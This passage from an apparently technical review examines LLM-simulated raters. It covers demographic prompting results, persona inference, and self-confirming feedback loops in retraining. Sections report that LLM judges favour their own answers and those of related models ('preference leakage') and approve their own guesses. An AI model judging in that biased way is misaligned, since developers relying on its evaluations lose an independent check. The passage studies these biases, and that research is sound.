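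The average effect on instruction-tuned models was close to zero because gains for some groups cancelled losses for others. The fit improved for White raters, men, and raters with a high-school or college education. It got worse for Black and Asian raters, women, and raters with graduate degrees. The fit fell most for Black raters, by 0.033, so models told to judge as a Black person matched them less well than models given no profile. The researchers conclude that profiles help majority groups and hurt minority groups. Their results for race and gender support this, but their results for education don't fully fit, because the profile helped raters with a high-school education, whom the models had fitted less well by default.

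The profiles reduced the fit mostly on offensiveness, where it fell by 0.074 for Black raters, by 0.035 for Asian raters and for women, and by 0.087 for Black women. The drop for Black women is equivalent to moving 35% of the ratings one step further from the real ones. On politeness, the profiles did not reduce the fit for any of these groups.

The next table helps explain the losses. It shows, in points on the five-point scale, how much each group's average rating differs from the overall average and how much the profile changed the ratings of instruction-tuned models.

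| Group | Offensiveness, real difference | Offensiveness, change with profile | Politeness, real difference | Politeness, change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

Women found the comments about as offensive as everyone else did, but models judging as women raised their ratings by 0.16 points. Giving models the profile of an Asian rater moved their politeness ratings in the wrong direction.

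Black raters did find the comments more offensive, and the profile raised the models' ratings by about one and a half times the real difference. A model that started from White raters' average would have to rise by 0.28 points to reach Black raters' average, so an increase of 0.32 is not unreasonable in itself. But because of where the models started, upward shifts generally moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings of offensiveness further from people's. A profile could therefore shift ratings in the same direction as the real difference and still make them less accurate.

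The opposite happened with politeness. Without a profile, the models' average politeness rating was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human average was 0.58. Profiles tended to raise the ratings, and almost any increase would have made them more accurate. But only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average. A developer who sees accuracy rise after adding demographics may therefore have corrected a general error without learning anything about the group.

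Instruction tuning seems to be one source of the uneven effects, because profiles improved the fit of base models for every group shown. It also raised the models' overall fit without a profile by 0.077, but concentrated their probability on one or two ratings. Base models spread their probability more evenly, which could have made their gains from profiles look larger than they were. The researchers therefore also checked how often a model's most likely rating was the group's most common one. On this measure, the base models' average gain from profiles rose from 0.014 to 0.032, so it was small but real. Larger models fitted people better in general but gained no more from profiles than small ones. Developers usually use instruction-tuned models as judges, so their less encouraging results are the ones that matter for training data.

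### More attributes and meaningless ones

A developer who finds "woman" too crude a description might add her age, education, income and politics. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the available attributes on five rating tasks, using five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They measured agreement with people on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, except for emotions, where they used accuracy.

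The paper's main conclusion is that agreement peaks when the prompt includes one to three demographic attributes and declines when it includes all of them. The toxicity results support this best. Mistral 7B's agreement rose from 0.276 with no demographics to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's political affiliation and whether they were LGBTQ, and no model did best with all eight attributes. For politeness, however, four of the five models did best without demographics, and adding race cut Llama 3.2 3B's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252. For offensiveness, adding race raised agreement for two models, and no combination of attributes raised it for the other three.

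The peak may be partly due to luck, because eight attributes can form 84 different sets of two or three but only one set of eight, which gave small sets many more chances to score high. There were also exceptions, such as a distilled DeepSeek model that judged sentiment best with five attributes. But on toxicity, most models did significantly worse with all eight attributes than with their best combination, and the full set had no clear advantage anywhere. A longer description of a rater's demographics therefore does not necessarily improve a model's judgments.

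Human ratings are little help in choosing which attributes to give a model. The researchers calculated how strongly each attribute predicted people's ratings and compared this with how well the models did when given that attribute. None of the 25 correlations, one for each model and task, was statistically significant. One possible reason is that different groups can react to the same words in opposite ways. In the sentiment data, words that predicted women's ratings tended to have the opposite association with men's ratings, a pattern that may be hard for a model to reproduce from the word "woman" alone.

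A model's ratings can also change just because the prompt has changed. Schäfer and colleagues tested this with placebo prompts, which describe the rater by facts that should be irrelevant, such as height, star sign, house number and favourite colour. The placebos changed the models' ratings substantially, sometimes more than demographic prompts did. Telling GPT-4o a rater's demographics changed its ratings by an average of 0.19 points for offensiveness and 0.25 for politeness, but changes of that size do not by themselves show that the model used the demographics.

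The one difference between the two kinds of prompt was that some demographic attributes had a consistent effect, while no particular placebo, such as a certain star sign, did. For example, the older the person Claude was told to be, the more its politeness ratings changed, from 0.16 points for the youngest raters to 0.26 for the oldest. The researchers take this as evidence that demographics systematically influence models. They may be right, but the influence could just as well be a stereotype that the model applies consistently.

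### Reward models have leanings too

Even if a judge got every group right, its ratings would usually go on to train or adjust a reward model, and reward models have social leanings of their own. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score every possible answer to survey questions on politics, science and personal life. The study converts the scores into something like a distribution of opinions:

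P(answer) = e^(score of that answer) / (sum of e^score over all the answers)

Elle compared the results with the answers of 60 demographic groups in OpinionQA. The order of the groups, from best fitted to worst, was fairly similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best fitted people from the American South and people with less formal education. Studies of LLM judges found almost the opposite, a lean toward college-educated raters, so a developer can't assume that the two kinds of model share a default rater.

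Each reward model's overall fit with people is harder to interpret. If two answers score 1 and 0, the formula gives them 73% and 27%, but if they score 4 and 0, it gives them 98% and 2%. Widely spaced scores therefore make a reward model's preferences look more extreme, even if it ranks the answers in the same order. The comparison between groups is more informative because it uses the same scores for every group.

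Elle also tested the reward models for stereotypes. In one test item, a Christian and a Muslim both fled after a bomb exploded, and the question is who probably planted it. In the version with no further evidence, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Across the whole test, one reward model never gave its highest score to an answer of that kind, while another strongly favoured such answers. In a second test, two of the seven models preferred stereotyped sentences to sentences that contradicted the stereotype. Several others showed little preference between the two, and sometimes little preference for either over nonsense. The problem varies from model to model, and some of it reflects poor language ability more than prejudice.

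Describing the target group in the prompt did not reliably help reward models fit that group. Elle tried three ways of describing the group and found only small effects. Most reward models fitted a group better without the description, and two became more likely to reward stereotyped text when given it. However, nobody had trained these models to use a profile, and Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. A reward model trained on real choices with profiles attached could do better, although Ryan and colleagues trained one that way and found no measurable gain in accuracy.

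### Judging from a rater's own record

A rater's past ratings provide information that demographic categories cannot. Kamruzzaman and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Orlikowski and colleagues that individual raters often differ more than demographic groups do. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski's team trained language models to predict individual raters' judgments. Occhipinti and colleagues cite that study as evidence that a rater's past ratings predict their judgments better than demographic labels do. Sorensen and colleagues' findings are consistent with this.

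In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, with "neutral" as a third option. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task, then watched a replay of the session and explained their reasoning aloud. Four language models read one to eight of an annotator's judgments and predicted that person's judgments on 60 other pairs.

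The best version gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight of an annotator's judgments and the annotator's reasons. It predicted the annotator's verdicts more accurately than the same model with no information about the annotator, by 9.9 percentage points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. Judgments and reasons from a different annotator helped much less, so the model had learned something specific to the annotator. The average gains across all models and numbers of examples were smaller.

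| What the model read | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the annotator | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgments and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Judgments and records of clicks and viewing times | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgments, reasons and records | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Collecting the reasons took about five times as long as recording clicks and viewing times, but the clicks and viewing times made the predictions worse. People's explanations of their choices can be unreliable, as Wu's swapped answers showed. These results suggest that an explanation can still reveal what standards a person applies, even if it is wrong about why they made a particular choice.

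Despite the gains from this method, the models still got about half the verdicts wrong on average, and the method did no better than always predicting an annotator's most common answer. That rule is a low bar for accuracy, though it would be useless for training an assistant because it can't show which responses a person prefers. In the 20–23% of cases where annotators disagreed with the consensus, He and colleagues report that the models predicted the annotators' verdicts correctly about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among three options. People who often disagreed with others were also among the hardest to simulate, though a developer would most need a personal model for their judgments.

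Simulated ratings can be useful for some purposes even when they don't match individuals. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* presents a way to estimate how good an AI system is when the available human raters are an unrepresentative sample. It combines their ratings with ones that a model gives while playing people of various demographics. The method predicts human ratings from the simulated ones and reweights the sample to correct for who is missing, and the estimate is valid if either step works well enough. This is a good use for imperfect personas, but it yields a population average, which doesn't show what a particular nurse would prefer.

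Training a separate model for each rater is a more ambitious approach. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, did this for two datasets, each with four annotators who had labelled pairs of sentences and explained their labels. On the dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a four-billion-parameter model predicted 49% of labels correctly when given only a profile of the annotator, 54% when given 50 of the annotator's own examples instead, and 64% after training on the annotator's record.

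The researchers then added a step called cross-annotator preference optimisation (CAPO). It uses direct preference optimisation, with the target annotator's label and explanation as the preferred response and another annotator's as the rejected one. The rejected response is only less typical of the target, not wrong. On the same dataset, this step made the imitations easier to recognise but slightly lowered label accuracy, to 63%.

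To measure recognisability, the researchers trained a classifier to identify an annotator from a group of explanations. The imitation score is

score = (I − O) / (H − O)

Here H is the classifier's confidence that the target annotator wrote the target's real explanations, I is its confidence for the model's imitations of the target, and O is its confidence for the model's imitations of other annotators. If H is 0.90, O is 0.20 and I is 0.95, the score is 1.07, because the classifier attributes the imitations to the target more confidently than it does the real explanations. The average scores in the main results were all below 1, though the highest was 0.995. Chen and colleagues warn that a score above 1 would mean "increased recognizability rather than more authentic human behavior".

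A model imitating a rater can become more recognisable than the rater by exaggerating the rater's habits. Suppose a rater calls an answer "too long" in 30% of explanations and other raters do so in 10%. If the model produces this complaint in 60% of its explanations, they would be easier to identify as the rater's than the rater's own. But because the complaint would appear twice as often as it should, an assistant trained on the model's ratings could learn to give answers that are too short for the rater.

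## When models check their own guesses

Developers could tolerate a model that sometimes stereotypes or exaggerates if their checks caught the errors, but language models also do much of the checking. A check is circular when it depends on the guess it is supposed to test, or on the model that made the guess.

### What could show a guess to be wrong

A check is only informative if a wrong guess would probably fail it. Suppose 60% of a model's guesses about raters are right, and an independent reviewer approves 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approved guess is right is

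0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 80%

Now suppose the developer has the model check its own guesses, and it approves 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. An approved guess then has a 61% chance of being right, so the developer has learned almost nothing. The results still look better than the independent reviewer's, because the model approves 93% of all guesses and the independent reviewer approves only 60%.

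Checks on rater profiles can become circular in three ways. A developer may test the profile on the same choice the model used to write it, for example by asking whether a "busy professional" would pick the two-line answer about the wine stain. The model that judges the profile may share the training and assumptions of the model that wrote it, such as the assumption that busy professionals like short answers. Or the developer may generate many guesses and keep the one that best predicts a handful of ratings, even though it may fit them only by chance.

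### The 91% accuracy figure

Balepur and colleagues report 91% accuracy for Llama 3.1 405B, based on testing its personas on the choices they were meant to explain. GPT-4o read each persona with the prompt and responses Llama had used to write it, but without the labels, and decided which response that person would prefer. The persona counted as accurate if GPT-4o picked the response that Llama had explained.

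Random guessing would score 50%, and a persona needs to contain very little information to do better. The persona "prefers concise answers" is enough whenever one response is clearly shorter, regardless of who the rater was.

The result does show that the personas fit the choices, which is a sensible minimum because a persona that pointed to the wrong response would be useless for training. Personas can also fail the test, and accuracy was lowest on the vocabulary dataset, where the models had to work out why a memory aid would help someone learn. GPT-4o also seems to read personas much as people do. Three doctoral students, two of whom co-wrote the paper, repeated GPT-4o's task on 100 judgments and agreed with it 90% of the time. Their agreement with one another was moderate, at 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

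However, the students, like GPT-4o, judged only whether the persona fitted the response, without any information about the person who made the choice. If the wine-stain rater was a retired dry cleaner who knew that the two-line method works, GPT-4o would still match "busy professional" to the two-line answer. Personas for the opposite choice also scored almost as well, so the figure is very weak evidence about the raters.

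The researchers knew that a persona can give away the answer when it comes from the pair used in the test. One test question asks for advice on hacking someone's identity. The persona from its own pair describes a security-conscious user who wants practical advice on protection "rather than simply being told what not to do", which reveals that one response offers advice and the other just refuses. So when the researchers tested the tailored assistant, they also used personas from similar training questions. For this question, they used the persona from one about hacking into an email account, which describes someone who puts legal and moral guidelines first.

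The source of the persona mainly affected judged quality. On Anthropic's dialogues, the tailored model lost on quality by 49% to 25% with borrowed personas and by 39% to 34% with personas from the test pair. On BeaverTails, switching to personas from the test pair turned a narrow loss into a 41% to 31% win. These personas may have contained hints about what a good answer included, or they may have been more relevant to the question. Such hints did not produce the tailored model's 72% to 10% win on personalisation in BeaverTails, because that comparison used borrowed personas.

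Even a borrowed persona describes someone Llama imagined. The personas that eight students wrote about their own needs don't have this problem, but they were used to test whether the assistant could follow a description, not whether Llama could infer one from a rater's choice.

### The best of ten guesses

Testing a guess on other choices by the same rater is better, but luck can decide the result if there are few of them. Suppose a model makes ten independent guesses about a rater, none of which has any predictive power, and a developer tests each on five comparisons. A useless guess gets at least four right with probability 6/32, or about 19%. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

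1 − (1 − 6/32)^10 ≈ 87%

The best of the ten useless guesses gets 83% right on average. A developer who sees only that guess would think it predicts the rater well, although its accuracy on new comparisons would be 50%. Testing on more comparisons makes the best score less misleading. The best useless guess averages 67% with 20 comparisons and 58% with 100.

A good guess can also lose to a lucky one. If one of the ten guesses really predicts 70% of the rater's choices and the other nine do no better than chance, testing them on five comparisons will identify the good one only about 30% of the time, with ties broken at random. Testing them on fifty will identify it about 90% of the time.

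SynthesizeMe, a method by Ryan and colleagues, chooses among ten explanations of a person's choices by testing them on a fifth of that person's record. The median person has 7 comparisons on Chatbot Arena and 22 on PRISM, so that fifth typically contains about one comparison on Chatbot Arena and four on PRISM. If all ten explanations predicted no better than a coin flip, at least one would almost certainly be right on a single comparison, and the best would average 86% accuracy on four. SynthesizeMe then uses the same few comparisons to select its examples.

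These calculations probably overstate the problem. The ten attempts are not independent, because they come from one model reading overlapping sets of choices, and if all ten were identical there would be nothing to select. Some of the explanations presumably also have real predictive power.

Selection also doesn't inflate the accuracy figures that Ryan and colleagues report, because they calculated them on later choices that played no part in the selection. A persona that had won by luck would do no better than chance on those choices. The risk is more that the surviving text may be false. They call the surviving explanations "validated reasoning", and a developer could easily store "values efficiency" as an established fact about someone when it had passed a test on only one comparison.

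### Judges that favour their own answers

Having a language model review each profile may not solve the problem. Sun and colleagues' self-audits gave little reason to trust a model's review of its own claims, and experiments on LLM judges show a related bias when models compare answers.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. The researchers measured

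self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

This measure compares different judges' rankings of the same answers, so a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes good answers. Every model favoured its own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the strongest preference, ranking its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

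Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the other judges are also models and could be wrong. Even so, some of the self-preference must be error. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked their own answers about 1.0, 1.4 and 1.7 on average, which adds up to 4.1. The true ranks of three answers must add up to at least six (1 + 2 + 3).

Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced self-preference by only 0.09 places, and removing the scoring criteria didn't reduce it at all. Anonymous review is therefore not enough to protect against this bias. Self-preference was about half as strong in simulated patient consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

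Clear criteria may not remove the bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used tasks where a program can check each requirement, such as avoiding commas or passing a software test. They counted how often a judge passed an answer on a requirement it had failed. On the programming tasks, eight of 12 judges made this mistake significantly more often with their own answers than with those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make it with its own answers, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. On the instruction-following tasks, the difference was significant for only two judges. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias on these tasks but did not eliminate it.

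Much of what earlier studies called self-preference may be confusion over hard questions. A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compared how readily a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how readily it votes for another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning, which would look like bias without the comparison, but it gave other models' wrong answers a chance 7.6 points higher. When the researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, only about half of the findings remained statistically significant.

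Confusion can't explain all of Ansari's results. A judge that ranked at random would move the best answers down the list, but Claude Opus 5, whose answers the panel ranked first overall, placed its own answers even higher than the other judges did. The control matters more for the two Qwen models, because their answers ranked last and random errors alone would have moved them up towards the middle.

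The preference extends to text from other models in the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models, and no model judged its own text. Each family's answers still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in their family than from the other three judges. The researchers also had people compare some of the answers blind, and the effect was just as strong after accounting for the human verdicts.

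Familiarity may partly explain the family effect. On average, judges found each word or word fragment in a relative's answer about twice as predictable as in an unrelated model's. Accounting for this difference reduced the effect by 61%, although the researchers caution that this doesn't prove familiarity caused it.

No model in these experiments judged a profile of a rater. A judge would probably be too generous to a persona written in a familiar style, but how generous is unknown. For the 91% figure, at least, the model that wrote the text (Llama) and the model that judged it (GPT-4o) came from different companies, although GPT-4o's instructions included the same five handwritten examples that Llama had worked from.

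### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on its output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

The score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score for a pair of teachers averages this excess over their two students. The table gives the results for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral 7B as the student.

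| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series of models | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

A score of 23.6% means that if a student wins half its comparisons on average across the two judges, it wins about 62% when its teacher is the judge and 38% when the other model is. The effect depends on the models, and between GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, at −0.1% for one type of student and 1.7% for the other.

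The judges seemed unable to recognise their students' answers when asked, with accuracy between 30% and 53%. But a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their original style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A judge can therefore favour related text without being able to identify it, so asking the judge whether it recognises the author does not protect against this bias.

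Most of these students learned by copying whole answers. In a version closer to training on simulated ratings, the large models only chose between pairs of responses, the students learned from those choices through direct preference optimisation, and leakage was 5.2%. A developer who uses one model both to simulate raters and to evaluate the resulting assistant should therefore expect somewhat inflated scores, but probably by much less than the largest figures. Leakage was generally worse on subjective questions than on ones with definite answers, which is a concern for preference data because matters of taste have no correct answer.

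### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

Developers may also use inferred profiles to study raters in general, for example to find out whether busy people prefer short answers. Even if most of the labels are right, the result can still be wrong.

Suppose 100 of 200 raters are busy, and half of each group prefers short answers, so being busy is unrelated to that preference. A model labels the raters after reading their choices. It wrongly labels ten people busy because they like short answers, and misses ten busy people because they like long ones. The other 180 labels, or 90%, are correct. But 60 of the 100 people labelled busy prefer short answers, compared with 40 of the other 100, and this 20-point difference comes entirely from the labelling errors.

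The same number of errors, spread evenly across both preferences, would not have created a false difference. A developer therefore can't judge from overall accuracy whether a conclusion is safe. That depends on whether the errors are related to the thing being studied, and they probably will be if the model inferred the label from the same choices.

The conclusion can also depend on which model produces the labels and how the developer asks. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons, and replacing a panel balanced across model families with one of a different make-up changed 18.5% of outcomes. The choice of statistic also mattered. The obvious measure of family bias compares a judge's support for models in its own family with its support for other models, so it also reflects the quality of their answers. By that measure,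 Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had none, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Comparing different judges' support for the same answers gave both a bias of 7.6 points.

Other conclusions are more robust. When Ansari and colleagues removed their scoring criteria, the judges still ordered pairs of answers the same way 91.5% of the time and chose the same winner 87.1% of the time. But they produced the same full ranking only 16.1% of the time, because answers of similar quality changed places. A developer can be more confident in a large difference between groups of raters than in a small one, and more confident still if the difference persists when the model and prompt change.

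Reading a persona can change a model's judgment. Balepur and colleagues had models choose between two responses, then choose again after reading a persona for each side. Models that had preferred the majority's choice changed their verdict 36% of the time, and those that had preferred the other response did so 49% of the time. The models had written these personas themselves, so the personas added no evidence about a rater.

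### Why a circular check doesn't make a guess false

A failed objection to a guess leaves it about as likely to be true as it was before, and so does a worthless check. In the example with the overgenerous reviewer, 60% of all the guesses were right, compared with 61% of those the reviewer approved. Two models may agree that busy people like short answers because they learned it from similar text, and the claim may still be true.

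A model's preference for its own answers can be justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested models on tasks with verifiable answers and found that stronger models favoured their own answers mostly because those answers were better. As models became more capable, a larger share of their self-preference was legitimate. A strong model may likewise be right to approve its own profile of a rater, but its approval doesn't give a developer independent evidence that the profile is accurate.

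New ratings from the person can test a profile, even if the same model writes the profile and makes the predictions. Suppose the model wrongly assumes that nurses want a gentle tone, writes this in a nurse's profile and predicts her choices from it. If she keeps picking the blunter answer, the predictions will be wrong. The held-out tests by Sorensen and colleagues and by Ryan and colleagues check predictions in this way, so their main results on human ratings aren't circular. Such tests still can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same choices.

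A model's judgment can also be informative if the developer measures how often the model approves a wrong guess. Ryan and colleagues did this by also having GPT-4o-mini match personas with random participants' statements.

Human ratings become less independent if models decide which ones to include. When Ryan and colleagues removed pairs on which five language models agreed, the Chatbot Arena data shrank from 3,927 pairs to 1,338. They wanted to exclude obvious choices and cases where someone had picked a nonsensical answer by accident or to cause trouble. But a person with a taste that none of the five models expected would look much like someone who had clicked the wrong button, and such unexpected choices are the most likely to expose a mistake the models share. Later ratings may also be less independent if an assistant trained on the profile has shaped the answers people can choose from.

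## How guesses confirm themselves over repeated training

Developers retrain reward models and assistants repeatedly, often on data that earlier versions helped produce, so a wrong guess about a rater can do damage beyond one round of training. If a developer acts on the guess that someone wants short answers, the next batch of data may contain more choices of short answers, which will look like evidence that the guess was right. This is self-confirming bias, an error that changes later data to appear to support it.

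### How a guess returns as data

A model's guesses about raters can confirm themselves when the developer adds its simulated ratings to the preference data for the next model. This is a form of self-training, in which a model learns from labels that it or a predecessor produced. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) analyses a version in which each round adds some examples labelled by people and some labelled by the current model, then retrains on the whole collection. Retraining made the study's classifiers more accurate but also more biased, so rising accuracy doesn't show that the loop is harmless.

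Developers already train assistants on simulated people. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant that learned when to offer help from interactions with model-written personas. The researchers warn that such personas may contain stereotyped links between demographics and behaviour, and that adding more of them may not help if they bring no new kinds of preference. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), fine-tuning a model to play personas made the simulated population less varied without making the individual personas more faithful.

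Real raters' choices can also seem to confirm a guess, because raters can choose only among the answers they see. Suppose an assistant trained on the guess that raters prefer short answers now writes them 90% of the time, and the developer samples two answers for each comparison. Both answers will be short in 81% of comparisons, both will be long in 1%, and there will be one of each in 18%. A rater who doesn't care about length will pick a short answer 90% of the time. Even a rater who picks a long answer whenever there is one will pick a short answer 81% of the time.

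The mixed pairs still show what this rater wants. A reward model that learns only from differences within pairs could infer this, though from less than a fifth of the comparisons. But a model that writes a profile from the rater's chosen answers could easily conclude that they like brevity.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this field, uses the term "self-fulfilling" for loops in which a model's predictions lead to decisions that confirm them. It also describes loops in which a group supplies less data each round until it disappears from the training set. Raters who dislike short answers might disappear this way if they stop using the assistant.

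Some feedback loops undermine the guess. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, notes that traffic predictions can become wrong when drivers jam the recommended route. Similarly, a user who keeps getting two-line answers may start asking for more detail, and a developer who counts those requests would have evidence against the guess.

### One wrong estimate over many rounds

A small invented model shows when simulated ratings make an error grow. Half of a group of raters truly prefers short answers, but the developer's first estimate, p, is 0.6. In each round, a share w of the new labels comes from people and the rest comes from a model trained on the current estimate. The human labels favour short answers half the time, and the model's labels do so with probability g(p). The next estimate is

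p_next = 0.5w + (1 − w)g(p), where g(p) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

The function g represents a model that exaggerates the majority. When p is 0.6, g(p) is 0.36/0.52, or 0.69.

With 20% human labels, the second estimate is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.69, or 0.65. The table shows what happens after that.

| Human share of new labels | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
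| 20% | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 40% | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 20%, model doesn't exaggerate | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The false estimate of 0.89 would look reliable to the developer, because every new batch of data is consistent with it. The human labels in each batch still split evenly, but only someone who looked at them separately would notice.

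To find the point at which errors stop growing, let e be the error, p − 0.5. Putting this into the formula gives

e_next = 2(1 − w)e / (1 + 4e²)

When the error is small, the denominator is close to 1, so each round multiplies the error by about 2(1 − w). That number is above 1 if people supply less than half of the new labels and below 1 if they supply more. The threshold is therefore w = 0.5, and at exactly that value the denominator still makes the error shrink, though slowly. Below the threshold, the error stops growing when 1 + 4e² equals 2(1 − w), which gives

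final estimate = 0.5 + 0.5√(1 − 2w)

The final estimate doesn't depend on the size of the first error. With 20% human labels, a first estimate of 0.51 also ends at 0.89, but takes about five rounds longer. A first estimate of 0.49 ends at 0.11. Two developers who start with almost the same data could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same people.

If the model doesn't exaggerate, g(p) = p and the error e becomes (1 − w)e after each round, so any fixed share of human labels eventually corrects the mistake. With 20% human labels, the estimate falls below 0.52 after eight rounds. With none, it stays at 0.6. In this setup, recycling labels preserves a mistake but doesn't make it grow unless the model exaggerates.

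Hardt proves a general version of this for language models trained on a mixture of real data and their own output, assuming unlimited data and perfect training. The share of real data can even shrink over time, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error disappears in the long run, but with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of it never goes away.

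Stronger exaggeration requires more human data. If g uses the power k instead of 2, each round multiplies a small error by k(1 − w), and the threshold becomes 1 − 1/k. At k = 5, people would have to supply more than 80% of the labels. A more realistic value of k may be 1.5, which would put the threshold at one third. When Occhipinti and colleagues told models to judge as Black raters, the models shifted their offensiveness ratings by about 1.5 times the real difference. The comparison is rough because the study used a five-point scale and measured only one round.

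Reaching the threshold doesn't guarantee a correct estimate either, unless the group is evenly split. Suppose only 40% of raters prefer short answers and half of the labels come from people. The estimate starts at 0.6, falls below the true value of 0.4 and settles at 0.25, because the model now exaggerates the majority that prefers long answers. With 20% human labels, the estimate climbs to 0.86, and the developer wrongly concludes that most raters prefer short answers.

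### Feedback through real people

When real people do the rating, the guess has to work through their behaviour. Hardt's main model divides a person's average response to an item into a part that doesn't depend on the prediction and a part that does:

average response = αf* + βh

Here f* is what Hardt calls the stable signal, such as the quality of a video, and h is the platform's current prediction of how long people will watch it. The prediction affects watch time because the platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently. The constants α and β set the strength of each influence.

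Retraining on these responses multiplies the error by β each round. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, the platform's influence is nine times as strong as that of the video's quality, but the error still falls by 10% a round and more than halves in seven rounds. The predictions eventually match f* exactly. If the same holds for raters, a weak but steady preference for detailed answers could outlast an assistant's strong push toward short ones.

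If β is above 1, the predictions grow without limit unless training penalises large ones. A penalty of strength δ changes the multiplier from β to β/(1 + δ). With a β of 1.2 and a δ of 0.5, for example, the multiplier is 0.8 and the predictions settle. If α is 0.1, they settle at a third of f*. They are then too small but still rank the items correctly, which is often enough for a reward model.

The ranking can go wrong if feedback is stronger for some items than for others. Suppose the stable part of people's response is 1.2 for detailed answers and 1.0 for short ones, but the feedback, β, is 0.2 for detailed answers and 0.5 for short ones. Without a penalty, retraining settles at the stable part divided by 1 − β, which is 1.5 for detailed answers and 2.0 for short ones. The developer would conclude that people prefer short answers. A guess about a rater could create such uneven feedback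 because it promotes one sort of answer over another.

Hardt's model also assumes that people have a stable preference to return to. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the preference change too. In their model, simulated users choose among a generator's outputs, the generator trains on the chosen ones, and the users' tastes shift a little toward what the generator now produces. The users choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to more than two options.

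In one experiment, researchers repeatedly trained an image generator on ten classes of picture, using simulated users with set starting preferences. When the users started out preferring aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they started out preferring cats, cats became dominant instead. When 90% of each round's training data came from an evenly mixed set of real pictures, all ten classes stayed near 10% whichever preference the users started with. When half the data was real and the users started out preferring aeroplanes, four other classes that the researchers tracked ended between 5.9% and 7.7%.

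The experiment is better evidence of narrowing than of self-confirming error, because the users did prefer aeroplanes at the start. Tastes also drifted slowly, and changing the speed of the drift didn't prevent the lock-in. The researchers prove that enough real data leads to a single stable outcome, but their bounds, which they note are worst-case, cover only synthetic shares below about one in ten billion at the settings they used. The evidence that 10% synthetic data is safe therefore comes from the experiment. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies the related case of a loop with several models.

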